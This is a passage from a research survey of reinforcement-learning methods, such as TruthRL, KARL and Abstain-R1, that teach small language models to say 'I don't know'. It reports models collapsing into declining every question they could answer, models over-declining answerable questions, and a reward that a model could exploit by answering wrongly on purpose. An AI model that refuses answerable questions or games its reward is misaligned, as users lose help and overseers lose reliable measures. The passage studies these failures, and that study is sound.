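Compared with the model trained without a penalty, the one trained with a penalty of 1 had an error rate 11.5 points lower and a correct-answer rate 7.5 points lower. It avoided 1.5 errors for each correct answer it lost, about nine times the random baseline of 0.17. With a penalty of 5, the ratio falls to 0.7, still about four times the baseline. Qwen's results are much better than those of Granite, which is a smaller model.

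The pattern also fits the comparison between always answering and always abstaining. A model that solves 85% of the puzzles gets more reward from always answering until the threshold passes 85%. With a penalty of 10, the model's abstention rate rose to about 90% around step 80, then fell back to 40%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

That last result was a failure of training. The higher penalty should have made the model somewhat more cautious, but the model never answered and so earned 0, even though a better policy was available. The model trained with a penalty of 10 made so few errors that it would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle even with a penalty of 20 per error.

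Success on these puzzles is weak evidence about factual questions, though. With practice, a model can get better at reasoning through puzzles, but it can't reason its way to a birthplace it never learned. A puzzle's wording also shows how hard it is, because the hard ones contain nested "if" and "if and only if" statements. The models abstained on 60% to 95% of the hard puzzles and 5% to 10% of the easy ones, but they could have learned much of this pattern from sentence structure alone.

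Responses were also limited to 4,096 tokens, and the penalty for exceeding the limit was one and a half times the penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, about 90% of responses to hard puzzles ran over the limit. The prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model couldn't reach a clear answer in time. Some abstentions may therefore have meant that a puzzle would take too long, which is useful to know but different from recognizing a missing fact.

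### Passing declined questions to another model

An abstention does less harm if something else can answer the question. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this with a cascade, a sequence of models in which each abstention passes the question to the next model. They used five versions of Qwen3-1.7B, ordered from the most cautious (a penalty of 10) to the one trained without a penalty. The cascade stops at the first version that answers.

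The cascade got 88.1% of the puzzles right and 11.5% wrong, with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. The final model alone got 85% right and 14.5% wrong. Asking that model up to 64 times and taking its most common answer gave about 88% right and 12% wrong, so the cascade's advantage over voting was almost entirely that it needed fewer queries. However, it requires storing five models, totaling 8.5 billion parameters.

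The cascade lost most of the reduction in errors because its last model almost always answers. A user who cares more about avoiding errors than about coverage could drop that model and accept that some questions will go unanswered.

Mohamadi and colleagues also tried asking the same model again whenever it abstained, which they call self-cascading. Each attempt can differ because the model samples its words at random. When the model trained with a penalty of 1 had up to 64 attempts, its correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and its errors rose from about 3% to 7%. Four attempts were enough for it to overtake the model trained without a penalty.

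So of the 19 points of abstentions that turned into answers, about 15 became correct answers. The model had been declining many puzzles it could solve on another attempt, which means it was abstaining too often. Asking again is less promising for factual questions, because a new line of reasoning can solve a puzzle but can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. Repeating the question until the model answers may just produce a guess.

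A more natural cascade for factual questions would use a larger model, a search engine or a person when the small model abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest human experts as a possible next step but tested only models of the same size. Abstaining too often would give the next stage more work, but the questions could still be answered. Qwen3-4B at *r* = 0.3 would forward 41% of the medical questions, and Granite at *r* = 0 would forward 79%, which leaves little reason to ask Granite first. The remaining wrong answers are a more serious problem, because those questions never reach the next stage.

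## TruthRL and KARL: reinforcement learning that can end in constant abstention

Granite declined every question when abstaining earned a reward of 0.3. A model can do the same when abstaining earns nothing, even if it could score higher by answering the questions it knows. Work on TruthRL revealed this risk. Researchers at Meta and two American universities released the method in September 2025.

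### TruthRL's results

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. It mainly trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using questions from CRAG, a benchmark that supplies up to 50 web pages with each factual question. It then tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two contain questions that require combining several facts.

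In one version of each test, the model could read retrieved documents. With documents, Llama's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. But documents supply facts the model lacks, so the version without them is a better test of whether a model knows its limits:

| Test, from memory | Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Errors removed per correct answer lost | Random baseline |
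|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | Llama 3.1 8B | 40.1%, 38.7% | 44.5%, 16.3% | 20 | 1.1 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 30.6%, 24.9% | 48.1%, 8.7% | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9%, 43.8% | 49.2%, 30.9% | almost no loss | 1.1 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 27.7%, 23.5% | 60.1%, 25.0% | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0%, 33.2% | 53.9%, 18.9% | 44 | 1.6 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 24.6%, 22.5% | 60.7%, 12.7% | 23 | 2.5 |
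| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5%, 8.2% | 64.7%, 16.0% | 21 | 6.2 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9%, 3.6% | 76.7%, 5.3% | 17 | 9.7 |

These ratios are far higher than R-Tuning's, though the largest are imprecise because they divide by losses of only a point or two. They also depend on which model TruthRL is compared with. Wei and colleagues trained a second version of each model with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else, so it almost always answered. This version of Llama got 42.8% right on CRAG and 47.4% on Natural Questions. Compared with it, the TruthRL version removed about 10 errors per correct answer lost on CRAG and 6 on Natural Questions, still far above the 1.3 and 1.1 expected from abstaining at random.

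Wei and colleagues also trained models of other sizes. The table shows their results on CRAG with documents. Each correct share is the paper's "truthfulness" score (the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones) plus the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.1%, 38.1% | 45.4%, 16.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0%, 48.9% | 45.1%, 21.5% |
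| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0%, 50.4% | 38.4%, 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8%, 56.6% | 43.5%, 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.2%, 58.2% | 27.1%, 18.2% |

Before training, the 3-billion-parameter models had error rates 18 points higher than the 32-billion-parameter model. After training, the error rates of all five models were within about 5 points of one another, and both 3-billion-parameter models gave fewer wrong answers than the untrained 32-billion-parameter model. The gap in correct answers didn't close in the same way. In a separate comparison, presumably with the same documents, GPT-5 got 67% of CRAG questions right and 25% wrong, so the trained small models gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 but also fewer correct ones.

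Changing the reward for abstaining had a gradual effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers on CRAG from 26.9% to 19.4%, while correct answers fell only from 57.7% to 56.6%. Raising it again to 0.5 cut wrong answers by another 3.6 points but also cut correct answers by 6.1 points.

DPO did much worse in the same setting. Llama still got about 44% of CRAG questions wrong after training once on a fixed set of response pairs. Rebuilding the pairs after each round lowered this to 29.5% in the third round, but it rose again in the fourth.

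The training also did little harm outside factual questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the share Llama answered correctly rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. By contrast, R-Tuning on the same CRAG questions made Llama decline 91% of the GSM8K problems.

In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues normally used a large language model to judge whether an answer was correct. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based check, Llama ended up declining about 96% of CRAG questions and getting almost none right. Such a check probably rejects many correct answers because of their wording, so the model appears to succeed less often than it does.

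### How failed attempts reward abstaining

In April 2026, Gao and colleagues argued that a fixed ternary reward can lead to constant abstention even with a good judge. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with TruthRL's reward, using 64, 128 or 256 questions per update. Correct answers fell early in training in all three runs. With 64 questions per update, the model soon declined every question. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

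Their explanation depends on how GRPO turns rewards into advantages, the numbers that determine how strongly training reinforces or discourages each response. Take a group of eight responses to one question, six wrong and two abstaining, with *r* = 0. The average reward is −0.75, so each abstention is 0.75 above the average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is

√((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8) = 0.433.

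Dividing by it gives each abstention an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58.

If *r* is −0.9 instead, abstaining is barely better than being wrong. The average falls to −0.975, and each abstention is only 0.075 above it. But the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of ten, to 0.0433, so the advantage is again +1.73. In a group of *G* responses with *k* abstentions and no correct answer, *r* cancels out, and the advantage of abstaining is √((*G* − *k*)/*k*) for any *r* above −1. A single abstention among seven wrong answers has an even larger advantage, +2.65.

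The reward does matter in groups that contain a correct answer:

| Group of eight | Advantage of abstaining, *r* = 0 | Advantage of abstaining, *r* = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstaining | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstaining | +0.71 | −0.27 |
| 4 correct, 2 wrong, 2 abstaining | −0.30 | −0.95 |

With *r* = 0, training discourages abstaining only if the correct answers in a group outnumber the wrong ones. Wei and colleagues write that any group with at least one correct answer discourages abstention, but the middle row is a counterexample.

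A model that knows less produces more groups without a correct answer. If it has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, all eight attempts fail about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). If its chance is 5%, they all fail 66% of the time.

Abstaining then makes groups with no correct answer more common. Suppose the model with a 30% chance of answering correctly starts to abstain on half of its attempts. Only 15% of its responses are now correct, and 27% of groups contain no correct answer. When it abstains on 90% of its attempts, 78% of groups contain no correct answer. Many of these groups consist entirely of abstentions and provide no training signal, but the rest still push the model towards abstaining.

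To see how common such groups are, Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Most of the groups that mixed abstentions with answers contained no correct answer.

### How abstention spreads to questions the model knows

The arithmetic so far explains why a model learns to decline questions it keeps getting wrong, which is the purpose of abstention training, but not why it then declines other questions too. Che and colleagues saw this happen to Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the simplified model they analyze, it happens only if answering every question loses points on average, decisions for different questions depend on shared parameters, and abstaining is a possible action.

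TruthRL may have usually avoided constant abstention because answering did not lose points on average. Given documents, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B got slightly more CRAG questions right than wrong, so answering everything earned it a small positive score. On Natural Questions, the Llama model that Gao and colleagues started from was wrong more often than right. Che and colleagues suggest that retrieved documents or carefully chosen questions protected TruthRL from constant abstention. But the two experiments also differed in other ways. For example, Wei and colleagues let their models reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while Gao and colleagues' models answered directly in at most 64.

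GRPO training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should pull a model that originally answered nearly everything back towards answering. Che and colleagues prove that this pull fades as the model approaches constant abstention. If *p* is the probability of answering, the effects of both the reward and the penalty on the decision to answer contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*). This factor is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only about 0.001 when *p* is 0.1%, so near constant abstention both effects almost vanish and the model keeps abstaining.

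In the collapsed Qwen2.5-1.5B, the measured training signal was zero from the reward and almost zero from the penalty. The collapse is also hard to spot during training because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like steady improvement.

Raising the penalty for errors doesn't have its intended effect in this state either. Once a model answers very rarely, a group of eight responses typically contains at most one answer. That answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The threshold for answering therefore moves to 50%, even if the designer set it at 82% with a penalty of 4.5. A model that is 60% sure should abstain under that penalty, but GRPO trains it to answer.

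Che and colleagues saw a collapse eventually reverse in a single run with Qwen2.5-7B. On questions the model could usually answer, the median probability of answering fell to about 0.01% within ten updates and stayed there for roughly 6,000 more. It then rose to nearly 100%, although the mean reached only 65%. Most training runs would stop long before this. For example, Gao and colleagues trained once on 19,200 questions, which takes only 300 updates at 64 questions each.

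### KARL's reward and its two stages

Wei and colleagues tried to reward abstention only where it was needed. Before training, they sampled 256 responses to each question and marked the questions the model never answered correctly. During training, abstaining on a marked question earned +1. This lowered Llama's truthfulness score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest this may be because the labels didn't change as the model improved.

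KARL, the method Gao and colleagues propose, judges each question from the responses the model is currently giving. It uses one of two rewards for each group of eight:

| Group | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one response is correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No response is correct | – | +1 | −1 |

KARL's reward affects groups where the model occasionally succeeds. With one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, it lowers the advantage of abstaining from +0.71 to −0.38. But in the group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, where no answer is correct, each abstention still has an advantage of +1.73.

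KARL handles groups with no correct answer by splitting training into two stages. In the first half of training, half of the questions use an ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, every response then scores 0, so the group doesn't push the model towards abstaining. The other questions use KARL's reward, which keeps the model abstaining sometimes. In the second half, every question uses KARL's reward.

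Gao and colleagues tested what each part contributes by retraining Llama 3.1 8B without it:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| KARL's reward throughout | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| First-stage mixture throughout | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Only the ordinary reward in the first stage | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% |

The last row shows the same problem that occurred with open-ended mathematics. After a first stage that never rewarded abstention, the model no longer produced any "I don't know" responses, so the second stage had none to reinforce.

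The method also needs training questions that the model often gets wrong. When Llama was trained only on questions it got right about 90% of the time, it declined 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Training on questions it got right about 10% of the time worked nearly as well as training on the normal mixture.

KARL's reward also lowers the confidence at which answering pays off. Suppose an answer is right with probability *p* and the other seven responses in the group all attempt the question. Answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average. Abstaining earns +1 if all seven others are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)⁷, and −1 otherwise, for an average of 2(1 − *p*)⁷ − 1. Answering is therefore better when

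*p* > (1 − *p*)⁷,

which holds when *p* is above about 20%. The threshold with TruthRL's reward is 50%. This calculation ignores GRPO's normalization, and KARL's threshold rises as the other responses start to abstain, but it suggests that a model trained with KARL should answer more often and make more mistakes.

With groups of four, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 32%. Llama did answer less often with that setting, getting 32.2% right and 12.0% wrong. Groups of 16 lower the threshold to about 13%, which should make Llama answer more often, but its results were almost the same as with groups of eight.

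### What KARL keeps and what it gives up

The table shows correct answers, then wrong answers, for the two models Gao and colleagues trained on Natural Questions. The prompt for the untrained models allowed "I don't know". "Always answers" means the model was trained with only the ordinary reward.

| Test | Model | Untrained | Always answers | Ternary reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7%, 55.3% | 56.3%, 43.7% | 34.9%, 11.5% | 42.7%, 16.7% |
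| | Qwen2.5 7B | 23.0%, 44.5% | 37.0%, 63.0% | 11.9%, 5.1% | 26.3%, 24.2% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6%, 27.1% | 76.8%, 23.2% | 61.4%, 6.3% | 67.9%, 8.6% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7%, 33.3% | 64.2%, 35.8% | 39.2%, 8.6% | 51.7%, 17.4% |
| BioASQ | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.8%, 43.9% | 66.0%, 34.0% | 39.0%, 4.0% | 57.7%, 9.5% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 43.2%, 35.0% | 60.7%, 39.3% | 25.2%, 7.0% | 43.0%, 21.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7%, 18.0% | 82.4%, 17.6% | 71.9%, 10.0% | 80.0%, 10.9% |
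| | Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0%, 11.1% | 87.6%, 12.4% | 83.6%, 8.2% | 87.2%, 10.5% |

On Natural Questions, KARL raised the untrained Llama's rate of correct answers by 4.0 points and lowered its error rate by 38.6 points.

But reinforcement learning can raise accuracy by itself. The version of Llama trained always to answer got 56.3% of the questions right, 17.6 points more than the untrained model. The untrained model had declined only 6% of the questions, so attempting more of them accounts for at most 6 points of that gain, and the rest came from better answers. The KARL version scored 13.6 points lower than the version trained always to answer, with almost a quarter fewer correct answers.

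KARL removed 2.0 errors for each correct answer lost, measured from that higher starting point. The ternary reward removed 1.5, and random abstention would have removed 0.78. KARL's ratio was higher than the ternary reward's in all eight comparisons, though only slightly for Qwen on BioASQ (0.99 against 0.91).

KARL also reduced performance on other kinds of task less than the ternary reward did. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, training with the ternary reward made Llama decline 28% of the problems and cut its correct answers from 64.3% to 53.4%. With KARL, correct answers fell only to 62.5%.

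Gao and colleagues sum up each model's performance with a score called Rely. If *T*, *F* and *U* are the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions,

Rely = (1 − *U*)(1 − *F*) + *U* × *T*.

For Llama on Natural Questions, the Rely score is 44.3 before training, 56.3 when the model always answers, 59.8 with the ternary reward and 66.8 with KARL. The paper claims that KARL scores best on every test for both models, but its table shows a higher score for Qwen on ARC-Challenge with the ternary reward (91.1) than with KARL (89.4).

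Rely can also reward hallucination, a more serious flaw that An and Xu pointed out when another paper used the same formula. Replacing a small share of abstentions with wrong answers changes Rely by that share times 2*U* − 1, which is positive when a model abstains on more than half of the questions. The Qwen model trained with the ternary reward abstained on 83% of Natural Questions and scored 26.0. If it had given wrong answers to half of the questions it declined, its score would have risen to 36.2.

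Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones avoids this problem. On that measure, KARL still beats the ternary reward in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is Qwen on Natural Questions, where the ternary reward scores 6.8 and KARL 2.1. If wrong answers count double, the ternary reward also wins for Llama on Natural Questions, by 11.9 to 9.3. Part of KARL's advantage therefore depends on tolerating more errors, as its lower threshold suggests.

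When a language model alone judged whether responses were correct, wrong or abstentions, training produced responses that could pass as either an answer or an admission of uncertainty. Gao and colleagues therefore first counted any response containing a phrase such as "I don't know" as an abstention, then judged the rest.

### Other ways to prevent the collapse

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the incentive to abstain for each group, but keeps TruthRL's threshold of 50%. It adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of every abstention, where *p̂* is the share of attempted answers that are correct. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, this raises the advantage of abstaining from +1.73 to +2.73. In a group with four correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions, it lowers the advantage from −0.30 to −0.63.

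TIAR therefore pushes harder towards abstaining in the same groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the collapse. It did not collapse in the reported experiments, but these ran for only 20 updates on 656 CRAG questions.

Pan and colleagues make the adjustment after normalization because changing the reward itself raises the group's average on hard questions, which weakens the reinforcement of the few correct answers. When they changed the reward instead, average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%.

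They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested them on AbstentionBench. The main measure was an F1 score combining the share of unanswerable questions a model declined with the share of its abstentions that were justified. For Llama, TIAR beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets. The paper also claims the best F1 in five of six categories, but this is true only if you combine both models' results and count ties as wins.

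Each result comes from a single training run, and multiplying the adjustment by 0.3 gave much worse results than multiplying it by 0, 0.5 or 1. This is more likely due to variation between runs than to a real effect, which makes the small improvements over TruthRL hard to trust. AbstentionBench is also a weak test of how models handle missing facts.

With An and Xu's semantic-confidence reward, the model always gives an answer and then adds "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention. During training, the model answers each question ten times, and a smaller language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. An answer in a group of at least five earns a reward if it is marked "sure", while an answer in a smaller group earns it only if marked "unsure". Because each answer is rewarded separately, training can reinforce both confidence in the common answer and doubt about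 the rare ones within the same set of ten.

Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, so An and Xu add a reward for matching the reference answer. Without this reward, the model called almost everything "unsure", because it could earn the full confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them all unsure. Constant abstention can therefore result from a reward that never penalizes errors.

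Training Llama 3 8B on ParaRel with both rewards reduced its correct answers on Natural Questions from 37.1% to 21.7%. R-Tuning on the same data reduced them to 10.8%, with nearly the same abstention score. The semantic-confidence reward thus kept twice as many correct answers as R-Tuning, but the model still gave over 40% fewer than before training.

Che and colleagues' fix also requires the model to answer every question, this time with a numerical confidence *c* between 0 and 1. After training, developers choose a threshold and hide answers whose confidence falls below it. The model can't learn to abstain constantly because abstaining is no longer an option during training.

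They train the model's confidence, *c*, with the Brier score, 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is highest when *c* equals the true chance of being right, *q*, and is then 1 − *q*(1 − *q*). But if this score is the only reward, the model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. When *q* = 0.3, an honest attempt earns 0.79 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 1. Adding 2 points for every correct answer fixes this by raising the honest attempt's average to 1.39.

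In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this training raised the share of questions above the threshold from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version ended with 98% above the threshold and 94% accuracy. These figures come from a mixture of questions designed to cause a collapse under the ternary reward, not from a standard benchmark. A small classifier computed the confidence from the model's internal activations, so it is unclear whether the model could state its confidence equally well in words.

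### Are the lost answers forgotten?

Forcing a model to answer after training shows whether it has forgotten the correct answers it stopped giving or can still produce them. Che and colleagues' collapsed 1.5-billion-parameter model could still produce them.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from a less extreme case. Its method, Binary RAR, trains models with a two-valued reward based on retrieved documents. Qwen3-8B trained this way learned to abstain but kept its accuracy when forced to answer.

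If the KARL version of Llama could still reach about 56% when forced to answer, its threshold for answering would explain KARL's 13.6-point loss, and a developer could recover some of those answers by accepting more errors. If it could not, KARL would have prevented the model from getting better at recalling what it knows, and changing the threshold would not help. Gao and colleagues don't report a forced-answer test. Their ablation suggests that both causes may contribute, because the version that spent longer in the first stage gave more correct answers but also made nearly twice as many errors.

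## DeclineCraft: an outside test of small models trained to abstain

Most of the results so far come from the researchers who designed the training, and they usually chose the test questions too. A separate team has since tested three released models, including Abstain-R1, on questions the models' developers had never seen.

### What Abstain-R1 claims

In *Abstain-R1* (April 2026), Liang, Zhai and Kang trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to decline unanswerable questions and identify the missing information. In one example, the model is asked for the value of *x*² + *y* without a definition of *y*. It should answer "I don't know" and point out that the definition of *y* is missing.

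Training began with SFT on about 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The questions came from 12 of the datasets in AbstentionBench. GRPO followed, using mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. Every response could earn 1 point for correct formatting, plus a reward that depended on the type of question:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know", right explanation | "I don't know", wrong explanation |
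|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | – | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

On answerable questions, this reverses the usual ternary reward, because abstaining scores lower than a wrong answer. A model that can't solve a problem should therefore guess unless the problem is probably unanswerable. This teaches the model to spot defective questions rather than to abstain when it lacks a fact. If *u* is the chance that the problem is unanswerable, abstaining with the right explanation scores *u* − (1 − *u*) = 2*u* − 1 on average, while a guess with no chance of being right scores 0. Abstaining therefore scores higher when *u* is above 50%, or above about 77% if the explanation is wrong.

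The main test, Abstain-Test, has about 2,900 questions, mostly from the same datasets as the SFT examples. The other two tests were new to the model. Abstain-QA is multiple choice, and SelfAware includes questions with no known answer.

| Test | Response | Qwen2.5 3B | Abstain-R1 3B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test, unanswerable | Declined | 9.4% | 68.1% | 52.2% |
| | Declined with the right explanation | 0.6% | 55.1% | 46.5% |
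| Abstain-Test, answerable | Correct | 48.8% | 57.2% | 78.6% |
| | Wrong | 32.4% | 22.4% | 12.9% |
| | Declined | 18.8% | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| Abstain-QA, unanswerable | Declined | 30.0% | 40.1% | 9.1% |
| SelfAware, unanswerable | Declined | 82.3% | 91.4% | 63.8% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that Abstain-R1 handles unanswerable questions about as well as much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. The table supports this, but DeepSeek-R1 is easy to beat here. On Abstain-QA and SelfAware, the untrained Qwen2.5 3B declined more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1 did.

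Prompting without training also achieved much of the improvement on Abstain-Test. When the prompt included five worked examples, one of them unanswerable, the untrained model declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions and gave the right explanation for 44.4%.

Training on unanswerable questions appears to have lowered Abstain-R1's accuracy on answerable ones. Its correct answers rose by 8.4 points, but a version trained without any unanswerable questions got 67.5% right, about 10 points more than Abstain-R1. Compared with that version, Abstain-R1 removed 0.93 errors for each correct answer lost, about twice the random baseline of 0.47.

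The overall gain also comes largely from mathematics, where correct answers rose from 46.6% to 71.2%. On world-knowledge questions, correct answers fell from 42.5% to 37.0%, wrong answers fell from 36.0% to 24.0%, and the share of answerable questions the model declined rose from 21.5% to 39.0%. The model avoided 2.2 errors for each correct answer it lost, against a baseline of 0.85, so Abstain-R1 learned something useful about factual questions even though its reward discouraged abstaining on them.

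### Questions about things added later

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026) is a test based on the video game Minecraft, whose developers keep adding items and creatures. Models were given access to the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The test has 700 questions that this version of the wiki can answer and 300 about things documented only later.

One of the 300 questions is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. A search of the old wiki finds pages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but nothing on copper. The model may use both the retrieved text and its own knowledge, so it should abstain only if neither contains the answer.

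The models in the test can't answer these questions, even though nothing is wrong with the questions themselves. They resemble questions about facts a model never learned, so they test self-knowledge better than a problem with an undefined *y* does. The wording provides few clues, since a simple classifier that ignored the names of items and other wiki topics was only slightly better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

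A response counts as a correct abstention only if it states that the model lacks the information. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would provide no protection. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because an old wiki can't show that an item doesn't exist today.

DeclineCraft tested Abstain-R1 3B and two Trust-Align models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Trust-Align uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses to train models to answer only from retrieved documents and to abstain otherwise. All three models were built from Qwen2.5, and each received five passages from the wiki with every question.

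| Model | Correct abstentions, unanswerable | Attempted, answerable | Accuracy, all answerable | Accuracy, attempted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 98% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | 96% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 57.4% |

(The whole-number percentages are calculated from the paper's other figures. Accuracy gives half credit for partly correct answers.)

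Both Trust-Align models declined nearly 90% of the unanswerable questions, but also declined more than half of the answerable ones. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by more than half.

### Did the models decline the right questions?

If a model mostly declines questions it would get wrong, its accuracy on the rest should rise. That accuracy rose by only 1.9 points for Trust-Align 3B and fell by 3.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter version. On answerable questions alone, the smaller model's abstentions removed 1.05 errors per correct answer lost, compared with 0.99 for random abstention. The larger model's abstentions removed 0.59, slightly below its random baseline of 0.65.

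This looks like almost random selection, but another result in the paper shows that part of the problem was Trust-Align 3B's lower accuracy on the questions it attempted. The original Qwen2.5 3B had an accuracy of 49.1% overall and 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, so it must have averaged about 57% on the 305 that Trust-Align 3B attempted. Trust-Align was therefore somewhat more likely to decline the harder questions. But its accuracy on the questions it attempted was only 52.2%, about 5 points lower than the original model's.

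The larger model shows the same pattern. The original Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered 52.4% of the questions that Trust-Align 7B declined and about 65% of those that Trust-Align 7B attempted. Trust-Align 7B itself correctly answered only 57.4% of the questions it attempted. Training taught both models to distinguish slightly between easier and harder questions, but it also made their answers worse, which canceled out most or all of the benefit.

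Abstain-R1 did much better. It removed about 20 points of errors on answerable questions and lost 4.2 points of accuracy, or about 4.8 errors removed for each correct answer lost. This can't all be attributed to better selection, because Abstain-R1 also used a different prompt that told it to reason before answering, which may have improved its answers.

The shares below, calculated from the published rates, combine the answerable and unanswerable questions to compare the small models with larger ones. A response such as "that item doesn't exist" to an unanswerable question is counted as wrong.

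| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Errors removed per correct answer lost | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 34% | 53% | 12% | – | 1.5 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 16% | 18% | 66% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 31% | 23% | 45% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 39% | 20% | – | 0.97 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 17% | 16% | 67% | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49% | 23% | 28% | – | – |
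| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 28% | 24% | – | – |

None of the three trained models gave more wrong answers than Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters. Abstain-R1 kept about nine in ten of its original correct answers, while the Trust-Align models kept fewer than half of theirs. These figures depend on the mix of questions, and with fewer unanswerable ones, Trust-Align's loss of correct answers would look even worse.

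### Along the trade-off or beyond it?

Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes how the three models balance abstaining against answering but does not improve the trade-off itself. They compared the three with 40 configurations of 27 other models, 13 of which they ran both with and without step-by-step thinking. For each share of answerable questions attempted, they found the highest rate of correct abstention among configurations that attempted at least that share. These highest rates form a frontier.

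Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking turned off, matched Abstain-R1's correct abstention rate of 87.7% and attempted more of the answerable questions (78.7% versus 73.1%). The Trust-Align models correctly abstained slightly more often, but the difference was within the margin of error, and they attempted far fewer questions than any of the 40 configurations. None of the three small models clearly beat the existing models.

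Extending the frontier is a demanding standard for a 3-billion-parameter model, since larger models set much of it. Qwen2.5 3B started well inside the frontier. It attempted about 98% of the answerable questions and correctly declined 35.7% of the unanswerable ones, while a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 also attempted about 98% but declined 73.7%. Reaching the frontier from there is a real improvement for a small model, even if it doesn't extend the frontier.

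Being near the frontier also means little for a model that rarely answers, since declining everything would give a perfect rate of correct abstention. A fairer test is to compare Trust-Align 3B with the original 3-billion-parameter model if the original declined additional questions at random until it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The original's rate of correct abstention would then rise to about 71%. Trust-Align 3B reached 89.3%, so it learned to recognize some of the questions it had no information about. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the corresponding figures are 81% and 89.7%.

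Access to the wiki improved both sides of the trade-off without any training. Across the 40 configurations, the average rate of correct abstention rose from 17.1% without retrieved text to 56.4% with it, and the share of answerable questions attempted rose from 90.6% to 97.3%. Relevant text seems to make it easier for a model to detect that a fact is missing.

### Was the test fair to Trust-Align?

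Trust-Align is supposed to abstain whenever the documents don't contain the answer, even if the model knows it. DeclineCraft counts abstaining as a mistake when the model knows the answer, so it penalizes Trust-Align for following its training. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results show how well the methods carry over to a new setting, not how well they do the job they were designed for.

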